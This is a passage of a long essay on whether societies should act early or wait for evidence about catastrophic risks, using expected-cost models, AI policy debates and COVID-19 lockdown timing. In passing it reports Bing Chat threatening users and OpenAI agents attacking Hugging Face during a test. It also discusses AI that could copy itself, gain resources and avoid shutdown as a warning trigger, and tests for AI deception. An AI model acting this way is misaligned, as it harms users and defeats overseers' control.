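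False alarms may make people less willing to respond to later warnings, a problem researchers call the *cry-wolf effect*. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter looked for it in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), a study of US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. They compared areas by their false-alarm ratio, the proportion of tornado warnings that no tornado followed. Where this ratio was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more, other things being equal.

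Simmons and Sutter did not observe whether people ignored the warnings, so something else about these areas could explain part of the difference. A single false alarm may also do little harm, as the evacuations for Hurricane Bertha suggested. But false alarms are hard to avoid when a danger is unlikely. If a government took precautions against twenty unrelated dangers, each with a 5% chance of being real, an average of nineteen would turn out not to be real. Critics could then cite about nineteen false alarms, even though every precaution might have been sensible.

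### Losses that nobody can undo

Waiting is most valuable when it keeps options open. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, shows that an irreversible decision has an extra disadvantage because it prevents people from acting on what they learn later. This is true even for someone who has no particular dislike of risk.

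For example, suppose a company can open a quarry worth 10 that would permanently destroy a valley. There is a 30% chance that the valley will prove to be worth 30, perhaps because a plant there yields a medicine, and a 70% chance that it will be worth nothing. If the company must decide now, digging is better, because the valley is worth only 9 on average. But if it waits for botanists to finish a survey, it can keep the valley if the plant is useful and dig if it isn't, which is worth 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 10 = 16 on average. Waiting is therefore better as long as the delay costs less than 6.

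In this example, waiting means holding back from the destructive activity. But people who want to wait for evidence about AI usually want development to continue while governments hold back from restricting it. Governments can still regulate later, but by then a developer may have released a system that nobody can recall. Regulation can be hard to reverse too. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that it may fix business models and legal categories before anyone knows which uses of AI will matter. Even so, regulation is easier to reverse than extinction, because a legislature can repeal a bad law.

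Extinction would also leave nobody to learn from the mistake. Aviation, by contrast, became safer partly because investigators studied crashes and airlines changed their practices. Any civilisation that can examine its history will find no extinction in it, even if it has survived mainly by luck, so that record is weak evidence that waiting is safe. The problem is less serious for dangers that also come in smaller versions. Governments can learn from a pandemic that kills a million people how to prepare for one that might kill a billion.

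### The cost of waiting

A simple model can help compare these arguments. Suppose a hazard is real with probability *p*. Protective action costs *c* and always works, while the catastrophe costs *K*. If the hazard is real, there is a probability *s* that a sign appears in time to act, and society acts whenever one does.

Acting now costs *c* whether or not the hazard is real. A society that waits pays nothing if the hazard is not real. If it is real, the society pays *c* when the sign appears and *K* when it does not. The expected cost of waiting, which is the average weighted by these probabilities, is therefore:

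*p*[*s* × *c* + (1 − *s*) × *K*]

Let *p* be 0.05, *c* be 10 and *K* be 1,000. Acting now means a loss of 10. If *s*, the chance of a timely sign, is 0.9, the expected loss from waiting is 0.05 × (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1,000) = 5.45, so it is better to wait. If *s* is only 0.5, the expected loss from waiting rises to 25.25, so it is better to act now. The two choices are equal when *s* is about 0.81.

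Society can therefore accept a chance of up to about 19% that the sign will not come in time. In general, the highest acceptable chance is *c*(1 − *p*) / [*p*(*K* − *c*)]. If the loss from the catastrophe were ten times as large, this would fall to about 1.9%. Larger possible losses therefore require more reliable signs to justify waiting.

Changing the assumptions can make waiting look better or worse:

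| Assumption | Cost of acting now | Cost of waiting if *s* = 0.9 | Waiting is better if *s* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action always works and there are no false signs | 10 | 5.45 | 0.81 |
| Early and late action each work half the time | 35 | 27.95 | 0.61 |
| Early action works 60% of the time, late action always | 30 | 5.45 | 0.40 |
| Early action always works, late action half the time | 10 | 27.95 | Never |
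| A false sign appears in 30% of cases where the hazard is not real | 10 | 8.30 | 0.87 |

Early action may work less often than late action if people do not yet understand the danger and choose the wrong measures. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about this situation, which makes waiting much more attractive. But the hazard may also become harder to control as it grows. If late action works only half the time while early action always works, society should act now even if a sign is certain to appear.

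False signs do only moderate harm in the table because they lead society to pay for protection it does not need. They would do more harm if they also made people ignore true signs. If people acted on only 80% of true signs, a 90% chance of a timely sign would become a 72% chance of action. Waiting would then cost 14.36, more than acting now. The same calculation applies to every other delay between a sign and public action, so even someone who expects clear signs of danger can have good reason not to wait for them.

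Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of calculation for AI. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of earlier journeys, but there is no similar record for AI catastrophes and no precise model of how one would happen. Estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. They add that nobody can reliably estimate the benefits a restriction would prevent, or the harm of limiting people's freedom on the basis of a disputed belief. Calculations with infinite losses also tend to produce absurd conclusions.

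The numbers support their point about disagreement. If *p* were 0.1% rather than 5%, doing nothing would cost only 1 on average, and spending 10 on protection would be wasteful even if no warning sign could ever appear. If *p* stayed at 0.1% but the catastrophe cost 100,000 rather than 1,000, society should wait only if *s* were above 0.90. The model therefore does not determine what a government should do about AI, but people can use it to identify what they disagree about. For example, two officials who give the same estimate of the danger may still reach opposite conclusions because one trusts the warning signs more.

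### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report*, which nearly 100 experts produced under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio in January 2025, calls this choice an *evidence dilemma*. Measures based on limited evidence may turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, but if governments wait for stronger evidence, a sudden advance in AI may leave them unprepared or make it too late to reduce the risk at all.

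Narayanan and Kapoor propose *resilience*, which means preparing society to withstand shocks and limit the damage. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they recommend "no regret" policies that would help however AI develops, such as early warning systems, more technical expertise in government and protection for whistleblowers. If such policies halved the damage from a catastrophe in the model from 1,000 to 500, waiting would be better whenever *s* was above 0.61, rather than only when it was above 0.81.

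Resilience is much less useful against a catastrophe from which nobody could recover. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this trade-off because they consider an uncontrollable superintelligence unlikely. They cautiously support some policies, such as releasing open models that anyone can download and modify, even though these could make a superintelligence harder to control. They also advise governments to be ready to change course if AI develops differently than they expect, which depends on signs of that difference appearing in time.

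Casper and colleagues object that people who want to wait for evidence assume it will arrive by itself. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, but Microsoft never published a report explaining what went wrong. Lawyers also commonly advise companies to be careful about recording dangers in writing, because an opponent could use the documents in court. If governments refuse to regulate until they have strong evidence, they may leave companies free to withhold it.

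Casper and colleagues therefore distinguish between rules about what developers may do with AI (*substantive regulation*) and rules about how they go about it (*process regulation*). In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition facts on the packet is process regulation. They accept that limited knowledge can justify postponing a ban, but they think it is a reason to introduce process rules sooner, because these rules produce the missing knowledge.

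They propose 15 measures, including a register of advanced models, independent risk assessments and mandatory reporting of serious incidents. By their count, in February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15, while the United Kingdom and the United States had each adopted one. The measures would mean more paperwork for companies, but several leading developers had already promised to carry out risk assessments.

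The model shows why such rules could be worthwhile. Suppose that monitoring costs 1 and raises the chance of a timely sign from 50% to 90%. Waiting then costs 6.45 in total, compared with 25.25 without monitoring and 10 for acting now. Monitoring would help less if the danger left little trace in developers' records, or if officials received the reports and did nothing.

Casper and colleagues also compare some calls for more evidence with the tactics of the tobacco industry. In 1965, a cancer doctor told Congress not to act on smoking without reasonably positive evidence. Casper and colleagues point out that five of the 17 people who wrote a 2024 article calling for evidence-based AI policy had ties to for-profit companies that the article did not disclose. These ties are a good reason to check the article's arguments carefully, but they do not show that the arguments are wrong. Casper and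 colleagues also disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor less than the comparison suggests, since both groups support rules that would produce more evidence.

### How far evidence would move sceptics

More evidence will not settle the argument if people draw different conclusions from it. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people sceptical about the danger from AI and 11 concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the study in April and May 2023 and published it in March 2024.

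At the start, the median sceptic put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.10%, while the median concerned participant put it at 25%. After eight weeks of reading and discussion, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain why they still disagreed.

The researchers also asked how people's estimates would change if certain events happened by 2030. These were the sceptics' median answers:

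| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event | Chance of existential catastrophe if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10,000 people or causes over $10 billion of damage within three days | 3% | 0.25% |
| Two AI disasters, the larger killing at least 100,000 people or causing at least $10 billion of damage (10-minute forecast) | 0.2% | 0.32% |
| The same two disasters (one-hour forecast) | 0.25% | 1.3% |
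| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown (one-hour forecast) | 1% | 1% |

The figure of 0.25% is for the smaller disaster, though people sometimes cite it as the sceptics' response to 100,000 deaths. Either disaster could also meet the definition through financial damage alone.

Someone with a very low estimate cannot expect to raise it sharply often, or the estimate should already be higher. But this does not explain why the sceptics would raise their estimates so little after two disasters. An event with a 0.25% chance of happening could raise an estimate of 0.1% to as much as 40% without inconsistency (0.1 ÷ 0.25). The sceptics seem to have thought that even a terrible AI disaster would be weak evidence that extinction would follow. Many argued that killing every human would be very difficult, and some expected society to respond well to early harm.

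These answers may not predict how people would really react. The concerned group's median estimate of existential catastrophe rose to 37% when it spent about ten minutes on the question of the two disasters, but was 17%, below its starting estimate, when it spent about an hour. Several concerned participants also became less worried during the study because governments had begun to pay attention to AI, although the group had generally not expected new policies to change its views much.

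AI has since advanced faster than forecasters expected in at least one area. In an earlier tournament in 2022, superforecasters predicted that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, while experts predicted 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. People who plan to wait for clearer signs may therefore have less time than they think, although this result does not show that the sceptics are wrong about extinction.

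People can also agree on what to do without agreeing on the probability. One sceptic described a 1% risk as high. Another thought that governments should respond to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity the same way they would to a 25% chance.

### Triggers agreed in advance

A government that decides to wait can still commit itself to acting later by setting a *trigger*, an observable condition that obliges someone to take a specified measure. For example, the council could decide to lower the reservoir within a day if the flow through the dam exceeds ten litres a minute. Engineers would then only need to measure the flow, and nobody would have to reopen the argument about the farmers' water.

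A good trigger for AI would be a finding that both sides regard as important. In the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, the best candidate was whether independent evaluators would find that AI could copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown. Nearly everyone agreed that such a finding would be a bad sign. If evaluators had not found this by 2030, the concerned group's median risk estimate would fall to about 23%. Even so, the answer would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair with one person from each group.

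The wording of a trigger also has to be specific. If it refers to an AI that "resists being shut down", a sceptic may picture a program that only technically meets the definition, while a worried person may picture one that defies a powerful government.

A company that sets its own trigger for action may change it once it becomes clear what the company would lose by acting. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, pledged in a 2023 policy to pause development if its safeguards could not keep up with its models' abilities. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

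The change may have been reasonable from Anthropic's point of view. A company that pauses alone could lose customers and staff while its competitors go on building equally dangerous systems. In the model's terms, it would give up a lot for an action unlikely to prevent the catastrophe. But Anthropic already faced this competition when it made the pledge, and a promise to stop is of little use if it lapses when stopping would hurt the company. The same doubt applies to other companies' voluntary triggers. A law that applied to every developer, with outside evaluators deciding when the condition had been met, would be more credible because no company would have to stop alone or judge its own case.

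Governments that rely on voluntary triggers should take this doubt into account. Suppose a government in the model waits because it sees a 90% chance of a timely sign and assumes that companies will then stop. If there is only an even chance that they will, the chance of both a timely sign and a stop is 45%. The expected loss from waiting then rises from 5.45 to about 27.7, nearly three times the loss from acting now.

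## The COVID-19 pandemic as a test

Within a few months in early 2020, nearly every government faced the same danger and had to decide when to act. That makes COVID-19 a better test of how societies respond to a growing hazard than most disasters, which strike one country or region at a time. It was also an easier case than many catastrophic risks, because experts had warned about pandemics for years and countries the virus reached later could see its effects elsewhere first.

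### From Wuhan to the British lockdown

Nobody knows when the virus first infected a human. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), the public inquiry into the British response, heard that genetic evidence pointed to some time between mid-October and mid-December 2019. The earliest reported case dates from 12 December, but it was reported only later.

| Date | Country | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2019 | China | Date of the earliest reported case |
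| 11 January 2020 | China | Authorities report the first death |
| 20 January | South Korea | First confirmed case |
| 23 January | China | Government seals off the city of Wuhan |
| 30 January | UK | First reported case |
| 4 February | South Korea | Government bars foreign travellers from the province around Wuhan |
| 20 February | South Korea | First death |
| 5 March | UK | First death in England |
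| 12 March | UK | Government asks people with a new cough or fever to isolate |
| 16 March | UK | Government advises everyone to avoid unnecessary contact |
| 20 March | UK | Government closes schools, pubs and restaurants |
| 23 March | UK | Government announces a full lockdown |

Britain locked down 53 days after its first reported case, which Dropkin (2020), in *COVID-19 UK Lockdown Forecasts and R0*, dates to 30 January. Only 18 of those days came after the first death in England, based on the dates in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, 2021). Britain had warning even before the virus arrived, because China had closed off a city of about 11 million people 60 days before the British lockdown, and the closure was reported worldwide.

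According to BBC News' *February warning Covid could swamp NHS, inquiry told*, Graham Medley, a disease modeller who advised the British government, told the Inquiry it was clear in February that the health service would be overwhelmed. He said civil servants would have known of these concerns.

In early 2020, the UK's official figures lagged behind the spread of the virus. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, published in November 2025, says that decision-makers did not realise how far the virus had spread because there was so little testing. The health department gave them misleading assurances, and many people believed that the country was well prepared. By 13 March, it was clear that there were several times more cases than officials had estimated.

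### What a week cost

If cases double every three days, they grow about fivefold in a week. Estimates of the actual speed in Britain vary. *Second Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* (2023) puts the doubling time in mid-March at 3.7 to 4.2 days, so cases grew between threefold and fourfold in a week. Dropkin used deaths in England and Wales to estimate a growth rate of 0.254 a day, which gives a doubling time of 2.7 days and almost a sixfold increase in a week.

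The Inquiry concluded that the lockdown should have begun a week earlier, and that this would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July 2020. The figure comes from a model that Knock and colleagues fitted to records of deaths, hospital patients and test results in seven English regions. They estimated that 48,600 people died in the first wave, then changed the date of the lockdown in the model. Starting it one week earlier reduced deaths to 25,600 (95% range 15,900 to 38,400), while starting it one week later raised them to 132,800, about 84,000 more than with the actual date.

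*Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, which used a simpler model, estimated that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 34,000 deaths by 1 June and let England leave full lockdown after 35 days instead of 69. If that is right, people spent longer under restrictions because of the delay.

The statisticians Simon Wood and Ernst Wit rebuilt the model by Knock and colleagues and came to a different conclusion. Much of the dispute concerns *R*, the average number of people whom each infected person infects. An epidemic grows when *R* is above one and shrinks when it is below. Knock and colleagues had allowed the rate of transmission to change direction only at 12 chosen dates, mostly those of government announcements or measures. These included 16 and 23 March, but not 20 March, when schools and pubs closed. The model therefore could not closely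 track any drop in contacts that began between the chosen dates.

Wood and Wit (2021), in *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?*, let transmission follow a flexible curve instead and corrected two of the assumed stages of the illness. With these changes, *R* had probably fallen below one some days before the lockdown. They concluded that the original model was not a sound basis for estimating how many people would have died under a different timetable. Wood's separate analysis of daily deaths, *Inferring UK COVID‐19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data* (2021), also suggests that infections were falling by the time of the lockdown. Neither result means that the lockdown had no effect.

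The Inquiry's executive summary also drew criticism for saying that modelling had "established" the number of deaths avoided. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, a letter of February 2026, objected that this overstated the certainty. The regulator had also confirmed with Ferguson, one of the model's creators, that the scenario moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier, so the figure does not show what an earlier lockdown alone would have done. In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, Connah replied for the Inquiry that "established" was too definitive, but that its conclusion about timing rested on all the evidence it had heard.

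Johnston (2026) reported in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* that two Oxford academics, Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, made a similar point about mixing legal and voluntary measures. They also complained, mistakenly, that the modelling had not appeared as a peer-reviewed study. A scientific journal published it in 2021.

The figure of 23,000 is therefore shaky, but the case for acting earlier does not depend on it. Infections were at least tripling each week in early March. Whether a legal order, official advice or fear turned the epidemic round, far fewer people would have been infected if it had happened a week sooner. Wood and Wit's result suggests that milder measures might have been enough, and the Inquiry says that earlier restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary.

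### Staying at home before the order

*Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2020) tested whether people cut back on shopping only once the law forced them to. It used location data from almost 45 million mobile phones in the United States, which recorded visits to 2.25 million businesses. Visits fell by about 60% between the start of March and the middle of April.

The virus frightened customers at the same time as it pushed governments to act, so simply comparing places and weeks with and without stay-at-home orders would make the orders appear responsible for nearly all of this. Goolsbee and Syverson therefore compared businesses in the same local area that were subject to different laws. Illinois, for example, ordered people to stay at home on 20 March, while neighbouring Wisconsin waited until the following week. In a group of towns on the Mississippi, only those on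 the Illinois bank, not the Iowa bank, were ever under an order.

Businesses on both sides of such borders lost most of their customers. Legal orders explained only about 7 percentage points of the 60-point fall in visits. When some states lifted their orders, trade recovered only slightly, by about as much as the orders had reduced it. Visits fell more where more people had died locally, and busy shops lost more customers than quiet ones in the same industry, as one would expect if people were avoiding infection.

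The method may understate the influence of government. When the governor of Illinois told people to stay at home, residents of Iowa heard the news too, and some may have concluded that the danger was serious. The comparison would count their caution as voluntary. Shop visits are also only a rough guide to infections, because people catch viruses at home and at work too.

Millions of people changed their habits within weeks without a legal order, which counts as mobilisation. This supports the idea that people need visible evidence before they act, but they don't seem to need to see the harm at first hand. Taken at face value, Goolsbee and Syverson's estimate implies that local deaths explain about half of the fall in visits to businesses. News from elsewhere presumably explains part of the rest. People in the West had not changed their habits much in January or February, when the deaths were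 in China and they could still hope that the virus would stay there.

People also had a private reason to be cautious, since someone who stayed away from a crowded bar in March 2020 was less likely to fall ill that month, whatever everyone else did. Individuals can't protect themselves this way against many other catastrophic risks. A person who fears that an AI company will lose control of its system gains almost no protection by cancelling a subscription, and has to persuade a government or the company to act. How quickly people stopped going to shops is therefore a poor guide to how quickly they would organise against such a risk.

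### Memories of SARS

Some countries had recent experience of a similar disease. SARS, also caused by a coronavirus, spread from China in 2002 and 2003, mostly within Asia, and South Korea had an outbreak of a related disease, MERS, in 2015. If people discount risks they have never lived through, we would expect these countries to have responded faster to COVID-19 than others.

*The determinants of COVID-19 morbidity and mortality across countries* found that countries with experience of SARS generally did better against the new virus. It cites earlier research by Ru and colleagues, who used Google searches and records of government measures to show that the public and the authorities in those countries reacted sooner. South Korea confirmed its first case ten days before Britain. South Korea's death rate was about five times lower than that of the United States, according to *Comparison of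 the efficacy of COVID-19 responses*.

China responded faster to COVID-19 than it had to SARS. *Appraisal of China's Response to the Outbreak of COVID-19* measures both responses from the date the first known patients fell ill, which was 16 November 2002 for SARS and 8 December 2019 for COVID-19. The state took no national measures against SARS until February 2003, and a nationwide response began only in April, after a second outbreak in Beijing. Against COVID-19, it had a national system of joint control running after 44 days and forceful measures in place within two months. Geography and the political system were roughly the same in both cases, but by 2019 China had become much richer and its scientists could identify a new virus far more quickly.

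Comparisons between countries are harder to interpret. *Global ecological analysis of COVID-19 mortality* found lower mortality in 2020 in countries that had recorded SARS cases, but also in those with younger populations, less obesity and more stable politics. More democratic countries had higher mortality. Most of the places that SARS hit hard are close to one another and share several of these features, so it is difficult to tell how much of their success came from experience with SARS. Their strong ties to China may also have led them to watch the news from Wuhan more closely.

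*Why were some countries more successful than others* notes that the United States did badly in the early months of COVID-19 despite having dealt with both SARS and MERS. This looks like a counterexample, but the country had seen only a small number of cases of either disease, and no American city had been through what Hong Kong or Seoul had. For most Americans, SARS was foreign news. Going by the earlier experiments on near misses, Americans may even have learned to expect such viruses to fade away before they arrive.

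In the same global analysis, countries with higher scores on an international index of health security did not have lower mortality, and neither did countries that had rated their own readiness highly. The index had ranked the United States first and Britain second in 2019. It covered things such as plans and laboratories, which help only if someone uses them in time.

Gallagher's flood insurance buyers had forgotten their flood within about nine years, but the memory of SARS seems to have lasted 17. One possible reason is that health ministries and hospitals had kept the lessons of SARS in their rules and training, so they didn't depend on public memory. Another is that a frightening epidemic is more memorable than a flood. The evidence isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

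### Forceful but late

Two essays from the first half of 2020 drew different lessons about AI from these events. In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, Krakovna (2020) challenged the hope that AI will be easier to manage if it develops gradually. Gradual development should give society experience with weaker systems, warning signs, and time to agree that there is a problem. She argued that society had all three advantages in the pandemic, but most of the world's institutions used none of them.

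Krakovna wrote that governments had learned from earlier epidemics but had not adapted the lessons to a virus that people could spread without symptoms. Western countries had at least a month's warning in which to buy protective equipment and prepare to test people, and most did not use it. In March, people were still calling the virus "just like the flu". Acting in time meant acting before there was a consensus and risking looking hysterical, while those who dismissed the danger looked like sensible sceptics. She expected the same problems with AI, and thought they would be worse because the danger is less tangible.

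Her argument is persuasive about Britain and the United States but too sweeping about the world, since countries that had suffered from SARS did use their experience, at least to some extent. She described her conclusions as fairly speculative, and one pandemic cannot show how institutions usually behave.

Governments' later responses to the pandemic give some support to both a pessimistic and a hopeful view. In a later review of her essay, Krakovna noted that Britain had delayed a lockdown against the Alpha variant because ministers did not want to cancel Christmas. The Inquiry also found that all four governments in the UK failed to recognise that threat until infections were critical, though it was "entirely foreseeable". But when the Delta variant appeared in March 2021, they postponed the easing of restrictions to give the vaccines time to work. Krakovna thought that governments had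 also reacted faster to Omicron, the next major variant, than to the original virus, although Canada and Britain banned travellers when it was already spreading at home. She concluded that institutions can get better at recognising warning signs with practice, at least when the new signs resemble the old ones.

Sammy Martin's LessWrong essay *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks* (2020) put more weight on how strongly people react once danger is near. Overlooking this reaction when making forecasts is called sleepwalk bias. The phone data and the British figures both fit this view well. Knock and colleagues estimated that each infected person in England infected 2.8 others at the start and only 0.68 by mid-April. People had cut transmission by about three-quarters, at enormous personal sacrifice, a few months after most of them had first heard of the virus.

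The two essays are compatible, since a society can react late but forcefully. In an epidemic, a forceful response works even after a delay. Infections fall once *R* drops below one, although people will have died because of the delay. Martin's point is therefore most reassuring for hazards that people can still reduce after they have grown, and much less so for hazards whose lead time may run out before the strong reaction begins.

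### Another February 2020?

In February 2026 Matt Shumer, who runs an AI company, published a widely read essay called *Something Big Is Happening*. He compared the state of AI to February 2020, when the virus was spreading but most people had not yet realised what was about to happen. He expected AI to transform work within one to five years, probably sooner rather than later.

Weeks, who works in AI communications for the insurer Manulife, accepts in *Fact checking AI claims* that AI is improving fast. But Weeks calls the comparison with COVID-19 fundamentally wrong, because the virus forced the whole world to respond within weeks, whereas AI spreads only as fast as large organisations adopt it. Morgan Stanley needed two years to take an AI assistant for its financial advisers from pilot to full use. In a survey of chief executives by the accountancy firm PwC, 56% of the companies investing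 in AI reported no return. Weeks also objects that the comparison equates doubt with denial, so readers who remember being wrong about COVID-19 may feel they have no right to ask for evidence.

These objections are good ones against a forecast about jobs but weaker against fears of catastrophe, because a dangerous system can do harm before companies reorganise their offices. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, were taking part in a test and had no customers.

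The epidemic also grew much faster than AI is advancing. Weeks cites a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that the length of task AI can complete doubles about every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. At three days per doubling, the epidemic had time for almost 18 doublings in the 53 days between Britain's first case and its lockdown. The same number would take AI about ten years at the slower rate and a little over four at the faster one. A government that delays by a week therefore loses far less ground with AI than in an epidemic. But an international treaty takes years to negotiate, and task length does not measure harm, so nobody can say how many doublings are safe.

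A bigger weakness of Shumer's comparison is that people remember February 2020 because of what followed. People also raised the alarm over SARS in 2003, which governments contained, and over swine flu in 2009, which turned out to be milder than many had feared. Comparing AI to either of those outbreaks would be equally justified and would lead to a calmer conclusion. In February 2020 there was also direct evidence to settle the matter, because doctors in Wuhan were already treating the same kinds of cases that hospitals elsewhere would soon receive. There is no such evidence for superintelligent AI, because no country has experienced it yet. The comparison is a fair reminder that a calm majority can be wrong, but it doesn't show that the majority is wrong about AI.

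### What lasted

If governments learned from COVID-19, the evidence should be in measures that outlasted the emergency. In 2022 the World Bank set up a Pandemic Fund to help poorer countries detect and contain outbreaks. Like the agencies that Peters and Hogwood counted, the fund can keep working after public interest fades, but it depends on donors who may also lose interest.

In May 2025 the member states of the World Health Organization adopted a Pandemic Agreement, more than three years after deciding to negotiate one. The United States had left the talks by then. The member states put off one of the hardest questions, which was how countries would share samples of dangerous pathogens and the vaccines that companies develop from them. They had to settle this in a separate annex before any country could sign.

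National reviews have also been slow. The British Inquiry published its findings on political decisions, with 19 recommendations, more than five years after the first lockdown. The UK government (2026) responded the following March, so if another pandemic had started before then, the government would still have been studying the last one.

The pandemic had the least effect on the rules for gain-of-function research. The If Anyone Builds It website argues that even a remote chance that such work had killed millions of people should have been enough to ban the riskiest experiments. Few laboratories do them, so a ban would have had few downsides. Yet in August 2025 the research was continuing largely unhindered around the world, and the website suggests that a ban may have become harder to achieve because the possibility of a laboratory leak had become a partisan issue. Krakovna had made the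 same complaint in her review.

The United States has gone further than most countries. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to restrict federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and to write stricter rules for it. Ending such funding removes one source of risk, but a virus that escapes from a privately funded or foreign laboratory would spread just as easily.

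## Cases in which societies acted before the disaster

Societies have sometimes taken precautions against a danger before it had hurt anyone. These cases are evidence against the view that people always need to see a disaster before they act. In the spring of 2020, by contrast, most Western governments acted forcefully only once people nearby were dying.

### Sleepwalk bias

In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016), the philosopher Stefan Schubert coined the term *sleepwalk bias* for forecasts that underestimate people's efforts to avert a disaster. Karl Marx, for example, predicted that the ruling classes would not act to prevent a bloody revolution, and later forecasters expected the world to run short of resources.

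Forecasters can overlook how people will respond to a threat, partly because extending a trend is easier than working out the response. They also mix up predictions and warnings. A *prediction* is a claim about what will probably happen, all things considered, while a *warning* is a claim about what will happen if nobody acts. Suppose an engineer says the river will flood the town in March, and the town raises the bank and stays dry. Her statement was wrong as a prediction but may have been right as a warning. Schubert suggests that people may prefer to predict disaster because listeners who hear a mere warning assume somebody will deal with it.

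*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, an essay that builds on Schubert's, explains how a forecast can change the risk it predicts. Suppose a disaster has a 40% chance of happening if nobody acts, and the government works harder to prevent it when the published forecast is higher, so that a forecast of *q* reduces the risk to 0.4 × (1 − *q*). A forecaster who publishes 40% lowers the risk to 24% and looks too gloomy, while one who publishes 10% lowers it only to 36% and looks complacent. The only forecast that equals the risk that remains after it is published is about 29%, the solution of *q* = 0.4 × (1 − *q*).

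*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends giving separate forecasts for different responses, such as a 40% chance of catastrophe if nobody acts and 5% if the government does everything it can. This would make some disagreements about AI easier to understand. Two people who put the chance of catastrophe at 5% and 40% may agree about how dangerous the technology is but disagree about how governments will respond.

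Schubert did not claim that people always act in time. He thought sleepwalk bias was a reason to be somewhat less pessimistic, which other reasons could outweigh, and he warned that optimistic forecasts can defeat themselves too. In his view, people are more likely to sleepwalk into a disaster in five situations:

- It arrives too fast for them to react.
- It is hard to observe, as with the financial crisis and possibly artificial general intelligence.
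- Voters care more about immediate problems, as with climate change.
- Conflict gets in the way, as before the First World War, or each country leaves the cost of prevention to others.
- The problem is technically harder than people first thought.

A commenter on Schubert's post added the example of the *Titanic*, which took more than two and a half hours to sink, yet its lifeboats left with empty places.

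### An inattentive humanity

In November 2023, Matthew Barnett, who writes about the future of AI, accused people worried about AI of a similar error, which he called "the assumption of an inattentive humanity". In a story about the coming decades by the AI researcher Marius Hobbhahn, somebody uses AI to create a virus that kills about 1,000 people, and the public forgets such incidents as quickly as an oil spill. Schubert had objected that people understand oil spills and don't expect one to lead to many more. He thought they would be much more alarmed by harm from a poorly understood technology that becomes more powerful every year.

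Barnett traced the assumption partly to an older picture of AI development, in which governments have little reason to regulate because a small team makes a breakthrough in a basement and nobody else notices until it is too late. He argued that if AI instead improves over years and companies sell it to millions of people, the public will see problems, experts will explain them, and governments will respond. He took the burst of AI policy in 2023 as an early sign of this response, since AI had so far done little harm.

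He also gave a 60–90% chance that, before 2035, the United States would adopt AI safety rules with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. Developers might have to test a model in a simulated world, for example, or use a second AI system as a lie detector. People can check this forecast, though they may disagree about what counts as sensible, and 2035 could be too late if dangerous systems arrive sooner.

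Barnett did not claim that such tests would be foolproof. He worried more about hasty, badly designed rules than about governments ignoring AI. His example was a 1998 US copyright law that made it illegal to bypass digital locks, even in some cases where nobody infringed copyright. Critics say the law discouraged research on cryptography and so made computer systems less secure. Barnett's argument is therefore a stronger answer to people who expect governments to ignore AI than to people who expect them to regulate it and fail.

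### Four early responses

Four well-known cases seem to support Schubert and Barnett. In each, people took costly or unusual precautions before the disaster they feared.

| Danger | What specialists knew | What people could see | Who acted first | Time to a major measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of the ozone layer | In theory, common chemicals would destroy ozone | No measured loss until scientists reported a hole in 1985 | Aerosol makers and US agencies | 4 years to a US ban on most aerosol uses, 13 to a treaty |
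| Recombinant DNA | Altered bacteria might spread disease | A planned experiment, but no illness | The biologists themselves | About 4 years from an early objection to the Asilomar conference |
| Asteroids | A large impact could devastate the planet | Old craters, then fresh scars on Jupiter in 1994 | Astronomers, then Congress and NASA | 18 years from a theory about the dinosaurs to a NASA search target |
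| Year-2000 bug | Two-digit dates would cause errors on a known day | Failures in tests and in some shops | Programmers and companies | More than 20 years from early warnings to most of the repairs |

### How much the ozone negotiators could see

Companies used chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in spray cans, refrigerators and foam because they were cheap, did not burn and were not poisonous. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland concluded that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where radiation breaks them down and releases chlorine. Other scientists had worked out a year earlier that chlorine at that height could go on destroying ozone for decades. The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet radiation that can cause skin cancer. At the time, nobody had measured any damage to the layer.

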